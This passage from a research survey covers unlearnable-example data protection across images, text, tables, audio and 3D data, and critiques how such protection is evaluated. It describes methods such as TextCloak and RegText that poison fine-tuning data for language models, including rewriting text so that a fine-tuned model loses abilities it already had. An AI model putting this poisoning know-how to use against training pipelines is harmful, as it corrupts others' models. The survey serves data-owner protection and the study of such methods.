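Ordinary error-minimizing noise made for all 40 CelebA attributes barely affects a network trained on a single attribute, but the MTL-UE version lowers the network's accuracy by 16 points. The CelebA figures are hard to judge without knowing the accuracy of always giving the more common answer, which can be well above 50% for rare attributes. The UTKFace results are clearer. A network trained only on gender reached 89.54% accuracy with ordinary error-minimizing noise and 56.81% with the MTL-UE version, which is close to guessing.

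Most of the protection comes from the label embeddings. When Yu and colleagues removed them from the error-minimizing version of MTL-UE, a joint network's accuracy on CelebA recovered to 90.75%. MTL-UE noise also remained effective after strong JPEG compression. At quality 10, a joint network on UTKFace reached 26.20% accuracy with MTL-UE and 77.57% with ordinary error-minimizing noise. The noise was less effective against transformers, and a separately trained ViT-B reached 84.78% on CelebA under the self-ensemble version.

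These results conflict with those of Ye and colleagues. Joint training made networks more vulnerable here, apparently because a shared encoder learns shortcuts for many tasks at once. Existing noise also did substantial damage on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. Error-minimizing noise lowered the share of correctly segmented pixels in a joint network from 75.01% to 46.22%, raised the depth error from 0.392 to 0.611, and worsened estimates of surface direction. MTL-UE lowered the segmentation figure to 16.04% and raised the depth error to 0.925.

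Dataset size could explain part of the conflict, since NYUv2 has only 795 training images and Taskonomy's small split has about 25,000. A network trained on fewer images may rely more on any shortcut it finds. Running MTL-UE on Taskonomy would be the most direct way to resolve the conflict. MTL-UE also does not always help. Self-ensemble protection alone held NYUv2 segmentation to 23.49%, compared with 33.13% when combined with MTL-UE.

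Liu, Zhao and Liu extend the idea to graphs, which represent items as nodes and their relations as links. A trainer might classify single nodes, classify whole graphs or predict missing links, and their method, MUGEN, produces one perturbed dataset meant to work against all three. It changes only the nodes' attributes, using a shared encoder with a separate output for each task. If an attribute is a category, such as the type of an atom, small changes are impossible, so MUGEN tries switching categories and keeps only the switches that lower its loss. An earlier approach drew switches at random from learned probabilities, and 49.4% of its updates on one set of molecules raised the loss.

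MTL-UE and MUGEN require labels for every task they protect. If the uses are known, the protector should include all of them when making the noise, then test the protection by training a separate network for each use, because joint training can make the protection look stronger than it is. For unknown uses, Qu and colleagues' generator has the best evidence so far, though only from its developers' own tests.

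## Text, sound, tables and other data

The methods for images depend on three properties of labelled photographs. An image has thousands of values that can each change slightly without anyone noticing, the loss has a gradient for each value, and the network predicts a single label, so a pattern that marks the label is enough to mislead it. Other data lack at least one of these properties. Words are discrete and can't be changed slightly, a row of a table may have only eight columns, and a language model writes a whole answer instead of choosing among ten classes.

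### Replacing words

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, adapted the error-minimizing loop to text. Their perturbation replaces the word w at one position with another word s. No gradient leads from one word to the next, but a network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the loss does have a gradient with respect to the embedding. The method uses this gradient to estimate the effect of each replacement:

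change in loss ≈ (e(s) − e(w)) · ∇L

Here e maps a word to its embedding, and ∇L is the gradient at e(w). One backward pass computes the gradients for all positions, and a matrix multiplication then scores every word in the vocabulary at every position. The program makes the lowest-scoring replacement that meets its constraints, and it changes only one word per text.

The estimate is rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes, and a replacement is a large one. For an untrained network on SST2, a set of short film reviews, the formula predicted that the loss would fall by 0.0004. It actually fell from 0.6931 to 0.6833, about 25 times as much as predicted.

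The 8/255 limit on pixel changes has no equivalent for words. Li and colleagues instead required the new word's embedding to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the old one, which lets "award-winning" replace "charming". Raising the threshold to 0.9 gives "lovely" instead, but the search becomes much slower and the changes protect the data poorly. The 0.5 threshold can damage the text, as in an altered review where a film avoids the obvious "with humor and commander-in-chief". For news articles and encyclopedia passages, they dropped the threshold, arguing that one changed word rarely alters the meaning of a long text.

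The surrogate was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. Replacements from the first round, when the surrogate was still untrained, protected the reviews and the news articles better than those from the last round. A barely trained surrogate also seems to help with images. In each of four news categories, five words made up at least 91% of the first-round replacements, and no word appeared in two categories.

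### Patterns a person can type

Because the search had settled on a few marker words, Li and colleagues tried adding markers by hand. They put an exclamation mark at the end of positive reviews, an "@" at the end of negative ones, and, for question answering, a symbol next to the answer in the passage. These markers need no surrogate model or computation, whereas one round of the search took about four hours for 3,200 news articles.

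The markers also worked on BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models with over 100 million parameters each. In one experiment, only the training articles in the "World" category carried a marker. A BERT model fine-tuned on this data correctly classified 1.5% of clean "World" articles and 93% of the others. Similarly, image classifiers failed only on birds when every bird image in the training data carried noise.

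Li and colleagues also compared mixed data with the clean-only baseline. The table shows how many points the remaining texts added to the baseline's test performance.

| Data | Share of texts with markers | Gain from these texts with markers | Gain from the same texts without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95% | +1 | +6 |
| Film reviews | 90% | +1 | +4 |
| Film reviews | 80% | 0 | +2 |
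| Question answering | 80% | −9 | +12 |

The marked reviews were almost useless to the trainer, and the marked passages harmed the model. However, a trainer who counted how often each symbol appears with each label would quickly find the markers and could delete them. Li and colleagues say their main concern is that such simple cues could be removed, but they did not test this.

### Language models that can already do the task

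A large language model can often do a task before anyone fine-tunes it. Its accuracy at that point is called zero-shot accuracy. A trainer whose fine-tuned model turns out worse can go back to the original, so protection below the zero-shot level gains the protector little. The more useful measure is the share of the benefit of fine-tuning that the trainer keeps:

share of gain kept = (protected − zero-shot) / (clean − zero-shot)

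Java, Shahid and Agarwal (2024), in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection*, tested a method called RegText on several such models. It inserts rare words that the dataset associates with one class, such as a director's name that occurs mostly in positive reviews. Each word w gets a score for each label y:

score = log₂ [ p(w, y)³ / (p(w) · p(y)) ] − 2 log₂(1 + F)

The first term is high when the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. In the second term, F is the number of times the word occurs, so common words score lower. The method inserts the top-scoring words at random positions and uses no surrogate, so it neither minimizes nor maximizes a model's error. The table gives selected results in percent.

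| Model and task | Zero-shot | Clean fine-tuning | RegText | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news topics | 34.47 | 91.00 | 38.00 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, news topics | 77.89 | 98.02 | 83.50 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini, film reviews | 91.57 | 97.79 | 87.47 | None |
| Phi-3-medium, mixed polarity tasks | 30.22 | 65.61 | 56.94 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B, mixed polarity tasks | 15.44 | 66.06 | 57.94 | 84 |

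The protection ranges from nearly complete to weak. It is weakest on the polarity tasks, where the test tasks differ from the training tasks and a model also has to learn to follow instructions. On these tasks, fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 31.30 points with clean data, 20.25 with texts that had random words inserted, and 12.51 with RegText data. Random words thus caused more than half of the loss, so part of the effect doesn't depend on which words are inserted.

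Java and colleagues varied the fraction of perturbed data only between 80% and 100%. Their comparison with error-minimizing word replacement is uninformative, because they applied the replacements to 3,200 of 96,000 news articles and left the rest clean. Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the settings, because the number of words the paper's algorithm inserts is 1% of the text's length, rounded down, which would leave a 43-word news article unchanged.

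### Rewriting text to damage a fine-tuned model

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TextCloak*, argue that a low training loss is a poor guide for language models, since a model with strong prior knowledge can fit the training text easily and still answer new questions well. They therefore measure the damage directly and train a second language model to cause it:

1. Give the rewriting model, Llama-3-8B, a batch of questions and answers, and let it write four alternative versions of the questions. The answers stay the same.
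2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the surrogate, Qwen3-8B, for one step on each version.
3. Measure each copy's loss on a few clean questions, usually eight.
4. Compute a reward for each version, and adjust the rewriting model so that versions with above-average rewards become more likely.

The reward is

loss on clean questions + min(similarity − 0.9, 0) + min(naturalness − 0.9, 0).

Similarity measures how close the new text is in meaning to the old text, and naturalness falls when the new text is harder for a small language model to predict. A version loses points only if either score drops below 0.9. Because the method learns from rewards, it needs no gradient through the words.

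TextCloak aims for what the protector wants, high loss on clean data, but approximates the full fine-tuning run with a single training step. DeepConfuse made the same approximation for images in 2019. TextCloak is neither error-minimizing nor error-maximizing, because its reward doesn't depend on the loss on the rewritten text.

The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percent. The word-replacement column uses the method of Li, Liu and Gao.

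| Task | Zero-shot | Clean fine-tuning | Word replacement | TextCloak | Share of gain kept with TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school science (ARC-Challenge) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 91.4 | 37.7 | None |
| Competition mathematics | 20.7 | 38.5 | 38.3 | 34.5 | 78 |
| Questions in many fields (MMLU-Pro) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 47.4 | 39.9 | 28 |
| Reading comprehension | 76.6 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 83.8 | 57 |
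| Programming | 74.0 | 80.2 | 77.1 | 72.9 | None |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 41.2 | None |

TextCloak severely damages performance on the science and medical questions, but training on the perturbed text still improves the model on three of the six tasks. The programming result is weak evidence because it comes from only 32 test problems. Word replacement, which Zhao and colleagues had to adapt from classification, lowered the average by 1.9 points, and RegText lowered it by 1.8.

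When only 20% of 1,000 training examples carried TextCloak's changes and the rest were clean questions from the same dataset, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 49.2% on ARC-Challenge and from 63.9% to 31.3% on MedQA. By contrast, noise on 20% of an image classifier's training data barely affects its accuracy. If the result holds up, TextCloak damages abilities that the model already had, in addition to withholding information, and someone who contributed only a small part of a large dataset could cause this damage.

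The results on models other than the surrogate call for caution because some scores seem to reflect more than knowledge. Phi-4 scored 17.5% on MedQA before fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because the scoring did not accept the form of its answers. Random text was also surprisingly harmful in some tests. Adding five random tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of each question lowered Qwen3-14B's score on MMLU-Pro from 55.6% to 12.3%, while TextCloak lowered it to 16.5%. Problems with the form of the answers could explain such large drops, but the mixing result is harder to explain because 800 clean examples should be enough to teach the right form.

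Very little work shows that anyone can protect text from large language models. RegText and TextCloak both concern fine-tuning. TextCloak's training sets have at most 1,200 examples, and the largest open model in its tests, GPT-OSS-20B, has about 20 billion parameters. Neither paper tests pretraining, where one owner's texts would be a tiny part of the data.

### Pictures paired with text

A model trained on pictures and text together can still learn from one if only the other is perturbed. MEM, a 2024 method for image-caption pairs, therefore adds error-minimizing noise to the picture and a few optimized words to the caption. It targets CLIP-style contrastive training.

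*To See is Not to Learn* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture. Its method, MMGuard, uses PGD to perturb the picture by at most 8/255 and inserts words into the question. It uses the same gradient estimate as for word replacement to shortlist the words, then runs the model on each candidate. The second step matters because an inserted word can change how the tokenizer splits the neighbouring text.

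MMGuard also tries to control the model's attention. A vision-language model computes attention weights, which set how strongly each part of the input influences each word of the answer. One variant rewards perturbations that draw attention to the inserted words and the most heavily perturbed parts of the picture. Another only requires the attention to differ from its pattern on the clean example. Both lower the training loss, so they are error-minimizing. Two other variants reverse the sign of the loss term and are error-maximizing. During training, the loss is often 10 to 100 times lower than on clean data with the error-minimizing variants, and much higher than on clean data with the error-maximizing ones.

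Fine-tuning the surrogate on protected data often left it no more accurate than it was before. On five models that the protector had not used, most accuracy drops were between 2 and 8 points. The table shows results on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision for the error-minimizing variant that directs attention.

| Task | Zero-shot, % | Clean fine-tuning, % | MMGuard, % | Share of gain kept, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
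| Everyday scenes (RealWorldQA) | 49.7 | 56.6 | 52.9 | 46 |
| Mixed visual reasoning (MMStar) | 49.7 | 60.7 | 56.3 | 60 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 14.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 91 |
| Documents (DocVQA) | 2.5 | 69.0 | 63.5 | 92 |

The trainer keeps about half of the gain on the first two tasks and nearly all of it on the others, where much of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The scores for the last two tasks are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that each has 200 test questions. A single score would then have a sampling error of about 3 points, so the smaller drops are weak evidence.

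When protected and clean data were mixed, accuracy stayed below that of fine-tuning on clean data at nearly all fractions of protected data. Zhao and colleagues conclude that even partial coverage is effective, but they compare every mixture with fine-tuning on the full clean dataset, not on the mixture's clean examples alone. The drop could therefore come from having fewer useful examples. The protection also makes the questions harder to read. Raters scored the protected text 2.0 out of 3 for naturalness, compared with 2.9 for the originals.

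### Tables with few columns

The number of values matters because small changes have to add up. In the earlier linear example, a perturbation of 8/255 in each of 3,072 colour values moved the score by 4.8, although every weight was only 0.05. In a table with eight columns and a similar limit of 0.03, the average weight would have to be 20 for the same change in score. A category such as a job title also cannot be changed slightly, and a changed row must still be valid.

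He, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UTOPIA*, start from the observation that models for tables rely on a few columns and largely ignore others that carry similar information. Their method uses both kinds:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean table and freeze it.
2. Find pairs of numerical columns with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction. In each pair, label the column with the larger average loss gradient as influential and the other as redundant.
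3. Take 20 PGD steps on each row. Change the influential columns to raise the loss on the correct label and the redundant ones to lower it, with five times the weight on the second aim.
4. After every step, clip the numbers to the budget and to their valid range. Change categories only by substituting other valid ones.

The noise is therefore error-maximizing in some columns and error-minimizing in others. Removing either part weakened the protection. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent for FT-Transformer, a network that treats each column as a token.

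| Dataset | Classes | Columns | Clean | Error-minimizing | Self-ensemble protection | UTOPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 2 | 8 | 87.62 | 73.52 | 61.54 | 45.36 |
| Software defects | 2 | 21 | 86.01 | 61.63 | 56.26 | 40.37 |
| Customer churn | 2 | 20 | 95.20 | 71.75 | 65.12 | 52.11 |
| Firewall records | 4 | 7 | 79.74 | 65.41 | 50.87 | 34.28 |
| Dry beans | 7 | 16 | 92.36 | 34.64 | 28.91 | 13.65 |
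| Spoken vowels | 9 | 14 | 96.88 | 46.78 | 40.37 | 21.32 |

UTOPIA is the strongest method on every dataset. But with two classes, accuracy below 50% protects the data no better than accuracy of 50%. A trainer who notices that the software-defect model is right only 40.37% of the time can reverse its answers and be right 59.63% of the time.

The noise also transferred to ten other models on the three datasets tested. One was XGBoost, which combines decision trees and is commonly used for tables. Its accuracy was 57% to 62% on house prices and 30% to 38% on vowels, depending on the surrogate. Mixup was the most effective of seven countermeasures and raised FT-Transformer's accuracy on software defects to 62.42%. In all their experiments, He and colleagues perturbed every row, so the effect of mixing clean and perturbed rows is unknown. They did not test adversarial training.

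They also prove a theorem that a linear classifier ignores the clean features if the noise has much higher variance than those features. The noise budget makes this condition hard to meet. If each column has a standard deviation of 1, noise of at most 0.03 in all 16 columns of the bean data has a total variance of at most 16 × 0.03² ≈ 0.014, compared with 1 for a single clean column. The theorem also assumes that noise and clean features lie in perpendicular directions, but the method adds noise to columns that correlate with the informative ones. The experiments are therefore better evidence for UTOPIA than the theorem.

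### Sound

A recording is a long list of numbers, so PGD works on it almost as it does on images. The difficulties are choosing which loss to lower and limiting how much of the perturbation people can hear. Most earlier voice protection targets synthesizers that imitate a speaker from a single recording, without further training. Unlearnable audio is meant to stop someone from cloning a person's voice by fine-tuning a speech synthesizer on a few minutes of their recordings.

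*Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) freezes a synthesizer and uses PGD to lower its error on each recording. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, found that lowering a synthesizer's complete loss works poorly. The generator in one popular system, BERT-VITS2, has eight losses. One of them measures the length of each sound and depends only on the text, so no change to the audio can affect it. A related system, VITS, has five losses, and noise that lowers one system's losses may not lower the other's.

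SafeSpeech therefore concentrates on the part of the loss that measures how well the synthesizer reproduces the recording, which most such systems share in some form. It looks for

δ that minimizes L(G(x + δ), x) + α · P(x + δ), with δ within a fixed budget.

Here G is the surrogate synthesizer, x is the original recording and P is a penalty for audible changes. P combines a standard estimate of speech intelligibility with a comparison of the recordings' frequencies over time. It is used in place of a limit on the size of the noise, which does not match human hearing well because people notice the same change more easily in a quiet passage than in a loud one. A further term, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is meant to hide more of the speech information.

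SafeSpeech protects voice recordings with error-minimizing noise. It is judged by whether the cloned voice sounds unlike the speaker and the speech is too poor to use, rather than by low accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues criticize earlier voice protection for leaving the speech too clear, since a clear recording in the wrong voice can still be used for telephone fraud. They tested ten synthesis models and report that computing a perturbation for one speaker takes about 11 seconds, after which it can protect continuous speech. SafeSpeech is also meant to leave unprotected recordings in the same training set usable, so a trainer with enough clean recordings of the same person could probably still clone the voice.

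### Shapes, regions and moving objects

A point cloud describes an object by the coordinates of points on its surface. Gradients can be used to perturb these coordinates, but points that move independently leave the surface and look like stray specks. *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (2024) applies the same transformation to every object in a class instead of adding noise.

A transformation such as rotation suits this data because it moves the points while keeping the distances between them the same. Turning a chair by 10 degrees moves a point one metre from the axis by 17 centimetres, but the object is still obviously a chair. If every class has its own angle, the angle predicts the label, and the protector needs neither a surrogate model nor a loss to optimize. However, a trainer can remove this cue by rotating every object at random during training, much as converting images to grayscale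 removes a tint.

Segmentation and tracking also use images, but the model predicts something other than one class label per image. UnSeg's generator targets segmentation, where a single pattern per image cannot reveal the label of every pixel. A tracker has no class labels and must find the same object in successive video frames. *Temporal Unlearnable Examples* (2025) addresses this case for personal videos. A useful shortcut there would have to help the tracker match an object across frames, which is closer to the matching task in contrastive learning than to classification.

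### Generated images

Protectors judge a defense against image generators, such as diffusion models, by how bad the generated pictures are or how much they differ from the original. The usual threats are copying an artist's style and fine-tuning a generator on photographs of one person. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues treat such defenses as a separate family from unlearnable examples because the defenses guard against manipulation and imitation instead of unauthorized training. They add that the research communities working on these families developed largely in isolation and use incompatible criteria for success. Low accuracy in a classification test is therefore no evidence that the same noise would stop a generator from imitating a picture.

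## Measuring whether the data are really unlearnable

A claim that a dataset is unlearnable usually relies on a single measure, the clean test accuracy of a network trained on it. Researchers disagree about how low that accuracy should be. It depends on when training stops and how the trainer processes the images, and its interpretation depends on the baseline the paper compares it with.

### Near chance or as low as possible

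The goal in the two-level problem is to find perturbations that maximize the trained network's loss on clean images. By that criterion, 6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is better protection than 10%. Ye and colleagues instead want the network to learn nothing useful. They argue that training on the data should move the parameters in directions that barely change the loss, not in the harmful direction that adversarial examples produce. The ideal result is then chance accuracy, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

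Accuracy below chance shows that the network has learned something about the classes. Suppose its predictions had nothing to do with the true classes. On a test set with K equally common classes, its expected accuracy would be

sum over k of P(network predicts k) · P(true class is k) = sum over k of P(network predicts k) · 1/K = 1/K,

whichever classes it favoured. A result clearly below 1/K is therefore as much a sign of learning as one clearly above it. With two classes, the trainer can simply reverse the answers. With ten, the trainer can label a few hundred clean images, find the most common true class behind each predicted label, and rename the labels accordingly.

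Chance accuracy does not prove that the data are unlearnable. A network that recognized every airplane but rotated the labels of the other nine classes by one place would score exactly 10%, and renaming the labels would raise its accuracy to 100%. Detecting this requires the full table of true and predicted classes, not just the accuracy.

If the owner only wants to prevent the trainer from getting a working model, either result is acceptable, provided that renaming the labels doesn't help. To keep information about the images out of the network, the owner should aim for chance accuracy and also test the network's features. If the classes are unequal in size, the baseline should be the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

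### The clean-only rule

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, gives the appropriate rule for partly perturbed data. If the perturbed examples are unlearnable, training on the mixture should be no better than training on its clean part alone.

Both networks also need the same number of training steps. With batches of 128, one pass through 50,000 images takes 391 steps, and one pass through 5,000 takes 40. After 100 epochs, the network trained on the mixture has taken 39,100 steps and the clean-only network 4,000. To match that number, the clean-only network needs about 980 epochs, with its learning-rate schedule stretched to the same length. Otherwise the baseline may be too low, which would make the perturbed images look more useful than they are.

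Published accuracies for a ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images range from 69% to 82%. This difference is larger than the effect of any of the eight kinds of noise that Liu and colleagues tested when they perturbed 90% of the images. A baseline from another paper therefore can't replace one trained on the same clean images with the same recipe.

Papers should report differences in accuracy in percentage points. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* describes its clean-only accuracy of 91.16% as over 30% higher than the 69.68% for the mixture. That figure is the relative increase, while the gap is 21.48 percentage points.

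### Peak and final accuracy

Most papers report accuracy at the end of training, but a trainer can keep an earlier version of the network. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on perturbed CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and tested it throughout. The table gives clean test accuracy in percent.

| Noise | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Four squares per class | 24.51 | 11.45 |
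| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 33.22 | 19.19 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 33.77 | 32.83 |
| Adversarial poison, 100 PGD steps | 45.02 | 11.59 |
| Adversarial poison, 250 PGD steps | 57.30 | 8.15 |
| Random at every pixel, class-wise | 66.58 | 11.64 |
| Adversarial poison, 250 MI-FGSM steps | 70.20 | 12.36 |

Three of these datasets have final accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, at about 11.5%, but their peak accuracies are 25%, 45% and 67%. The 250-step PGD poison has the lowest final accuracy in the table, but it was seven times less effective when training stopped at epoch 8. Sample-wise error-minimizing noise ranks weakest by final accuracy but among the strongest by peak accuracy.

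Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend judging noise by the highest test accuracy a network reaches during training, because people routinely stop early and keep the version that does best on validation images, even when they don't suspect the data have been altered. The validation images have to be clean, but 100 are enough to tell an accuracy of 57% from one of 8%, since the sampling error at 57% is about 5 points.

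Final accuracy is still worth reporting because it is what a trainer with only perturbed images would get. Peak accuracy also depends on the learning rate, and low rates can raise it considerably, so finding it requires trying more than one training schedule.

### Useful features behind low accuracy

A network can classify badly and still have learned to extract useful information from images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed this for adversarial poisons by retraining the network's last layer on 5,000 clean images. They ran the test on many kinds of noise, using the network saved after each epoch. The table compares the best result with the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-18 after ordinary training on the same kind of perturbed CIFAR-10 data.

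| Training images | Ordinary training | With a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | – | 35.97 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 14.49 | 34.09 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 24.56 | 39.56 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 26.86 | 41.02 |
| Synthetic | 25.75 | 43.31 |
| One pixel per class | 15.35 | 47.70 |
| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 58.73 |
| Random at every pixel, class-wise | 10.03 | 66.79 |
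| Class-targeted adversarial poison | 7.96 | 69.99 |

Networks trained on the two datasets with the lowest ordinary accuracy learned the most useful features. Ranking the methods by ordinary accuracy alone would therefore favor the two that were worst at keeping information out of a network.

The figures are meaningful only when compared with the first row. Even random layers preserve some information about colour and texture, and the new last layer learns from clean labels, so 40% accuracy is barely above what an untrained network provides. A second baseline, a whole network trained on the same clean images, shows whether the features have practical value. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this baseline reached about 69% accuracy, nearly as high as the best result in the table.

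How useful the features are depends on when in training they are taken. With autoregressive noise and class-wise random noise, useful features appeared in the first epochs and then deteriorated, so a test of only the finished network would miss them. With adversarial poisons, the features kept improving.

The result also depends on the data and the architecture. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with sample-wise error-minimizing noise reached 16.12% accuracy with a new last layer, about twice the 8.13% from random weights. A vision transformer trained on any of the 11 perturbed versions of CIFAR-10, including those with either form of error-minimizing noise, scored at least 7 points higher than the same transformer with random weights. Another network may therefore learn more from perturbed data from which a ResNet-18 learns almost nothing useful.

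### Budgets, baselines and copied figures

A method can look better than its competitors because it is allowed larger perturbations. For example, CUDA, which applies class-wise filters, stopped protecting CIFAR-10 when Liu and colleagues reduced its pixel changes from an average of 22/255 to at most 8/255.

Limits on the length of the perturbation need converting before anyone can compare them. For an image with d colour values and a perturbation of length ‖δ‖, the typical change per value, in steps on the 0–255 scale, is

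255 · ‖δ‖ / √d.

Liu and colleagues allowed synthetic noise a length of 1, which corresponds to 4.6 steps on CIFAR-10. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) allowed the same type of noise a length of 1.30, or 6 steps. A length of 1 is a much stricter limit on a 224 × 224 photograph, where it corresponds to only 0.7 steps.

Larger budgets also make noise harder to remove. In tests by Qin and colleagues, JPEG compression restored accuracy to 80.72% with error-minimizing noise of 8/255, but only to 55.96% at 16/255. A new method tested at 16/255 could appear more resistant to compression than older ones tested at 8/255 simply because its budget is larger.

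The low-learning-rate fine-tuning in *When Priors Backfire* has a weak clean baseline, reaching only 84% on clean CIFAR-10. Results from such a recipe are little evidence of how well the perturbations would work against a trainer whose recipe reaches 95%.

When results come from single runs, researchers can pick the published figure that makes their own method look best. Four papers report the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with neural tangent noise, and their figures are 12%, 23%, 30% and 41%. A new method that lowers accuracy to 20% beats this noise by three of those figures but loses to it by the first. Some of the variation comes from the training recipe and some probably from the noise itself, so a good test repeats both the noise generation and the network training.

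Copied figures can look like independent confirmation. One 2026 paper reports accuracies for networks trained from scratch on error-minimizing noise that match the 2021 figures to the last digit. With 10,000 test images, each image changes the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, the smallest difference a two-decimal figure can show. If repeated runs vary by one point, or 100 images, two runs would agree exactly about once in 350 tries at best, and a whole set of figures would almost never match, so the numbers almost certainly come from the earlier paper. Copying is acceptable if the paper marks it, but copied numbers do not replicate the result and may come from a different training recipe than the figures beside them.

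### The argument from later models

Even careful tests cover only the networks that exist at the time. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that published data must also withstand every later model. The perturbation can't be changed after release, but a trainer who has copied a picture can keep trying better methods for as long as the picture is useful.

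A trainer who finds a method that works on old pictures can train on those and ignore new ones, so adding better noise to new pictures does not stop them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race between trainers and people who add noise to pictures.

They tested two public tools for perturbing face photographs, Fawkes and LowKey. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Both tools make adversarial examples against existing feature extractors, in the hope that other extractors will respond the same way. The trainer's system stores the features of every collected photograph and gives a new photograph the name attached to its nearest match.

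The main experiments used over 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. One person perturbed all of their collected pictures, while everyone else left theirs clean. The test used clean pictures of the protected person, and the error rates are averages over 20 choices of that person. Against a standard extractor, the tools raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%.

The protection disappeared when the trainer used the tools too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran them on photographs of 265 people and fine-tuned the extractor to recognize each person in both original and perturbed pictures. The system then identified protected people as well as it identified anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector that found perturbed pictures with 99.8% precision and recall, so a trainer could discard those pictures and keep any clean ones.

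A trainer who knew nothing about the tools could just wait:

- The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only on the extractor it targeted.
- The April 2021 update caused a 100% error rate on its new target and worked on several older extractors. It failed against MagFace, an extractor published one month before the update.
- LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a version of CLIP fine-tuned on faces. When a person had perturbed their collected pictures with LowKey, that model misidentified 16% of the clean test pictures of them, compared with an error rate of about 8% when nobody used protection.
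- If a person had perturbed half of their pictures with the old Fawkes and half with the new one, the error rate on the new version's own target was 6%.

An experiment on ordinary photographs showed the same trend over a longer period. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made adversarial examples against four networks available in 2015, with a budget of 16/255. A network from late 2015 classified 8% of these images correctly, compared with 49% for the best one from 2018 and 57% for a vision transformer from 2020. Some later networks did worse than earlier ones, but a trainer can pick the best network available.

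These tests are only indirect evidence about unlearnable examples. Fawkes and LowKey have to fool an extractor trained on other pictures, whereas most unlearnable noise acts on a network while the network learns from it. The argument still applies, and results on older noise support it. Simple countermeasures and pretrained networks now recover much of the accuracy that error-minimizing noise removed in 2021.

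The best reply is that protection does not have to last forever. Faces are an unusually hard case because they change slowly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that a system trained on pictures of someone at 20 can recognize them at 30. Photographs of this season's products lose their value much sooner, and their owner may be satisfied if copying becomes slow or expensive for two years. Using a secret random choice to generate each user's noise might also stop a trainer from learning the noise through a public tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concede this, but add that designing such noise is an open problem and that a trainer could still defeat it by waiting.

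The reply succeeds for some data, but it replaces the claim that data are unlearnable with the claim that they take more effort to learn from for a while. It also applies only to owners who would have released the data anyway. People who publish photographs because they trust the noise may end up with less privacy than if the tool had never existed.

### Certified bounds

A certificate is meant to replace tests on a few networks with a mathematical bound on what a trainer can achieve. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, propose a bound called (q, η)-learnability and compute it as follows:

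1. Train a surrogate on the perturbed data, adding random noise to its weights during training so that it learns to tolerate such noise.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the surrogate and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
3. Measure the clean test accuracy of each copy and sort the results.
4. Report the accuracy at the quantile q̄ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ), moved up slightly to allow for sampling error.

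Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose someone shifts the surrogate's weights by any fixed vector of length at most η and then adds random noise of the same kind. The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least q, the resulting network's clean test accuracy is at most the reported figure.

Wang and colleagues use q = 0.9 and, for their largest radius, η = 1 and σ = 0.8. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and adding η/σ = 1.25 gives 2.53, so q̄ is 0.994. With the allowance for sampling error at 99% confidence, the certificate is the second-highest accuracy among the 1,000 copies.

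They also design noise to lower the certificate. They compute error-minimizing noise while randomly varying the surrogate's weights, so that it works on many nearby networks. On CIFAR-10, the certificate was 13.43% for their noise, 13.65% for one-pixel changes and 14.33% for ordinary error-minimizing noise. The paper's headline reduction of up to 18.9% on ImageNet is relative, and amounts to less than half a point because all the certificates there are around 1% or 2%.

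The 90% probability is over random noise added to a surrogate's weights, not over the people who might train on the data. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise with σ = 0.8 moves the weight vector a distance of about 0.8 × √11,000,000, or 2,650. No one trains a network by adding that much random noise to a surrogate.

Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on their data and found that corresponding weights differed between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. They take this as a sign that the certificate covers separately trained networks. But that standard deviation corresponds to a total distance of about 33, which is far more than the permitted shift of 1 and far less than the distance to a typical noisy copy, 2,650. The theorem therefore gives no bound on the accuracy of any particular trained network.

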